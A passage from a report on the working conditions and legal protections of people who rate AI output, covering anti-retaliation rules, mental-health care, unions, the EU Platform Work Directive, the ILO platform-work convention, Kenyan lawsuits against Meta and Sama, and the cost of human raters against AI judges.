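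Under a rule against retaliation, an employer would have to show that it dropped a rater for some reason other than her complaint. AWU-CWA and TechEquity ask for this protection, and Silva cites 2025 press reports that GlobalLogic fired workers who had raised concerns about pay and conditions. Managers would have to keep better records, and might hesitate to remove a careless rater who had recently complained. The rule can't stop a client from ending a whole contract. For that reason Equidem, AWU-CWA and TechEquity want the client to share legal liability with its intermediaries.

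Mental-health care is the most expensive protection in the table, though the cost falls to $1,500 a week if only a fifth of the raters see distressing material. In the survey, 62% of respondents said their employer offered no support. UNI Global Union, an international labour federation, and an alliance of content moderators' unions have published eight protocols for safe moderation. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture, suggests limiting work with distressing material to between six months and a year. Counsellors also need to be independent of management. Grace said Sama's counsellors had lunch with senior managers, so a rater might not tell them that the guidelines upset her. Better care would protect raters even if strain doesn't change their labels.

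Collective bargaining could make the other protections last. In 2024 Google Help workers at Accenture won a contract with six weeks' severance pay, 30 days' notice of layoffs and a ban on keystroke monitoring. The main terms listed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity don't give workers a say over guidelines. But a union can pass on an objection without naming the rater who raised it, which removes most of the $174 risk in the earlier example.

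### The law in December 2026

The EU's Platform Work Directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write its rules into national law. According to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), citing EUobserver, only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. One researcher it quotes fears that the Czech Republic may use the change to weaken protections elsewhere in its labour law.

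Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* explains that the directive covers online work done in the EU for any platform that uses automated monitoring or decision-making, wherever the platform is headquartered. If the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise (Legal 500, *The EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that workers can also contest significant automated decisions and demand that a human review them.

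Under the EU directive on platform work, a rater whose account an automated test has suspended should be able to ask a person to review the decision. But that person might confirm that she failed the test without checking whether its answer key was sound. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that platforms must also consult workers' representatives before substantially changing such systems. If a new answer key counted as a substantial change, raters would see a new definition early, though the directive mainly concerns how platforms manage people.

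The EU's platform work directive has two large gaps for raters. It doesn't cover work done in Nairobi or Manila, and it leaves governments to decide whether a platform and its intermediaries share liability. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) describes a Polish draft that would also apply the presumption of employment to intermediaries.

A treaty could reach more countries. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193 on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) says the convention covers data labelling and protects collective bargaining and safe working conditions whether or not the worker is an employee. The convention does not presume that platform workers are employees, according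 to Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work* (2026).

The convention needs two ratifications to come into force, according to Benin Web TV's *Digital economy* (2026), and will bind only the countries that ratify it. The United States voted against it and is unlikely to ratify it, according to National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026). About a fifth of the American survey's respondents were independent contractors, who have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime. The definition of a platform in the ILO's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026* (2026) also requires "automated decision-making systems", so the treaty may not cover an outsourcing firm whose supervisors assign work themselves.

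The most important court cases in Kenya concern Facebook moderators, but they could affect anyone who labels data for a foreign client through an intermediary. Daniel Motaung, a moderator at Sama, sued in 2022, alleging that the firm fired him for trying to form a union. A group of about 185 colleagues sued in 2023. Meta argued that it was not their employer and that Kenyan courts could not hear the claims. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could face trial, though it overturned an order to keep paying the moderators in the meantime, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*.

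The moderators have not yet won damages. allAfrica's *Kenya* reports that the labour court "ruled in favour" of them, but the order it describes only requires a Meta executive to attend for cross-examination. The case returned to court on 19 October 2026, with allegations including human trafficking, union-busting and unfair dismissal (Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) lists the parties). In a separate suit, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) from Meta and Sama, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. If the courts hold Meta liable, other clients will have a financial reason to check how their intermediaries treat workers.

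### Raters' organisations

Court cases that last four years don't help a rater who has a doubt about this week's guidelines, so some workers have organised. In Kenya they formed the Data Labelers Association. Its president, Joan Kinyua, told Arends that technology companies obey strict labour laws elsewhere, but "when it comes to a country like Kenya, there's nothing to follow." This is an overstatement, since Sama cited Kenyan law on redundancies and the courts let the moderators sue Meta. It would be more accurate to say that the law is enforced slowly.

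Data Workers United, a new international network, held its first event online in late November 2026, with more than 100 people. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports that it will offer training and support for labour disputes over the next two years and hopes to hold a world congress in autumn 2027. The people and groups behind it are data workers from countries including Argentina, Kenya and Germany, the Berlin organisation Superrr, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Miceli, who did the fieldwork in Buenos Aires and Sofia, is head of research. It gets its funding from a philanthropic organisation in the network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, so it depends on a donor as well as its members.

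Participants at the first event asked how to organise when confidentiality clauses forbid them to talk about their work. A Venezuelan colleague advised them to start by talking to others and collecting information. The network's stated aims are pay, protection and respect, but raters who compare experiences could also discover that two projects for the same client define "safe" differently, or that a rule everyone found confusing has disappeared without explanation.

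### Would the work move elsewhere, or to AI judges?

Critics can object that protections will cost raters their jobs, and some raters agree. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for the supplier Telus in Missouri, expects to lose his job when the state's minimum wage rises to $15. Governments also worry about losing jobs. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs.

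Clients can already save far more by moving work abroad than by avoiding the procedures in the table. If Grace worked five eight-hour nights a week, she earned about $1.33 an hour, less than a tenth of the American median. A client that still hires Americans is probably paying for their English or knowledge of the country, so a 2% rise in cost is unlikely to make it move. The threat is more serious between low-wage countries, where a client could move from Kenya to the Philippines for a small saving. Clients would gain less by moving if they were liable for conditions wherever their raters live. The ILO's treaty could also narrow the differences if enough competing countries ratify it.

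Weak protection doesn't secure jobs either. Sama's staff had little protection, and more than 1,000 of them lost their work. Google stopped working with Scale AI in 2025 after Meta announced that it would buy 49% of the company, reportedly to keep Google's plans from a rival. Scale AI then cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors.

AI judges are a stronger competitor. A comparison that takes five minutes at $15 an hour costs $1.25 in wages, or $1.38 if all the protections in the table except the pay rise add 10%. If an AI judge costs one cent per comparison, it is more than 100 times cheaper either way, so the protections hardly affect the choice. Developers who still pay people want something that the judge can't provide. On a fixed budget of $100,000, though, the protections would cut the number of human comparisons from 80,000 to about 73,000. An owner might accept 9% fewer labels to learn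 early that a definition is wrong, because the missing labels would have repeated the mistake.

Some raters already expect AI to replace them. One who works on Google projects said, "We've rated AI tasks that were literally about rating AI tasks." As AI judges take over routine comparisons, the remaining raters will handle more of the hard cases and check the judges' work. Each rater will then be responsible for catching more of the mistakes in the definition, so employers will lose more if they make it risky for raters to speak up.
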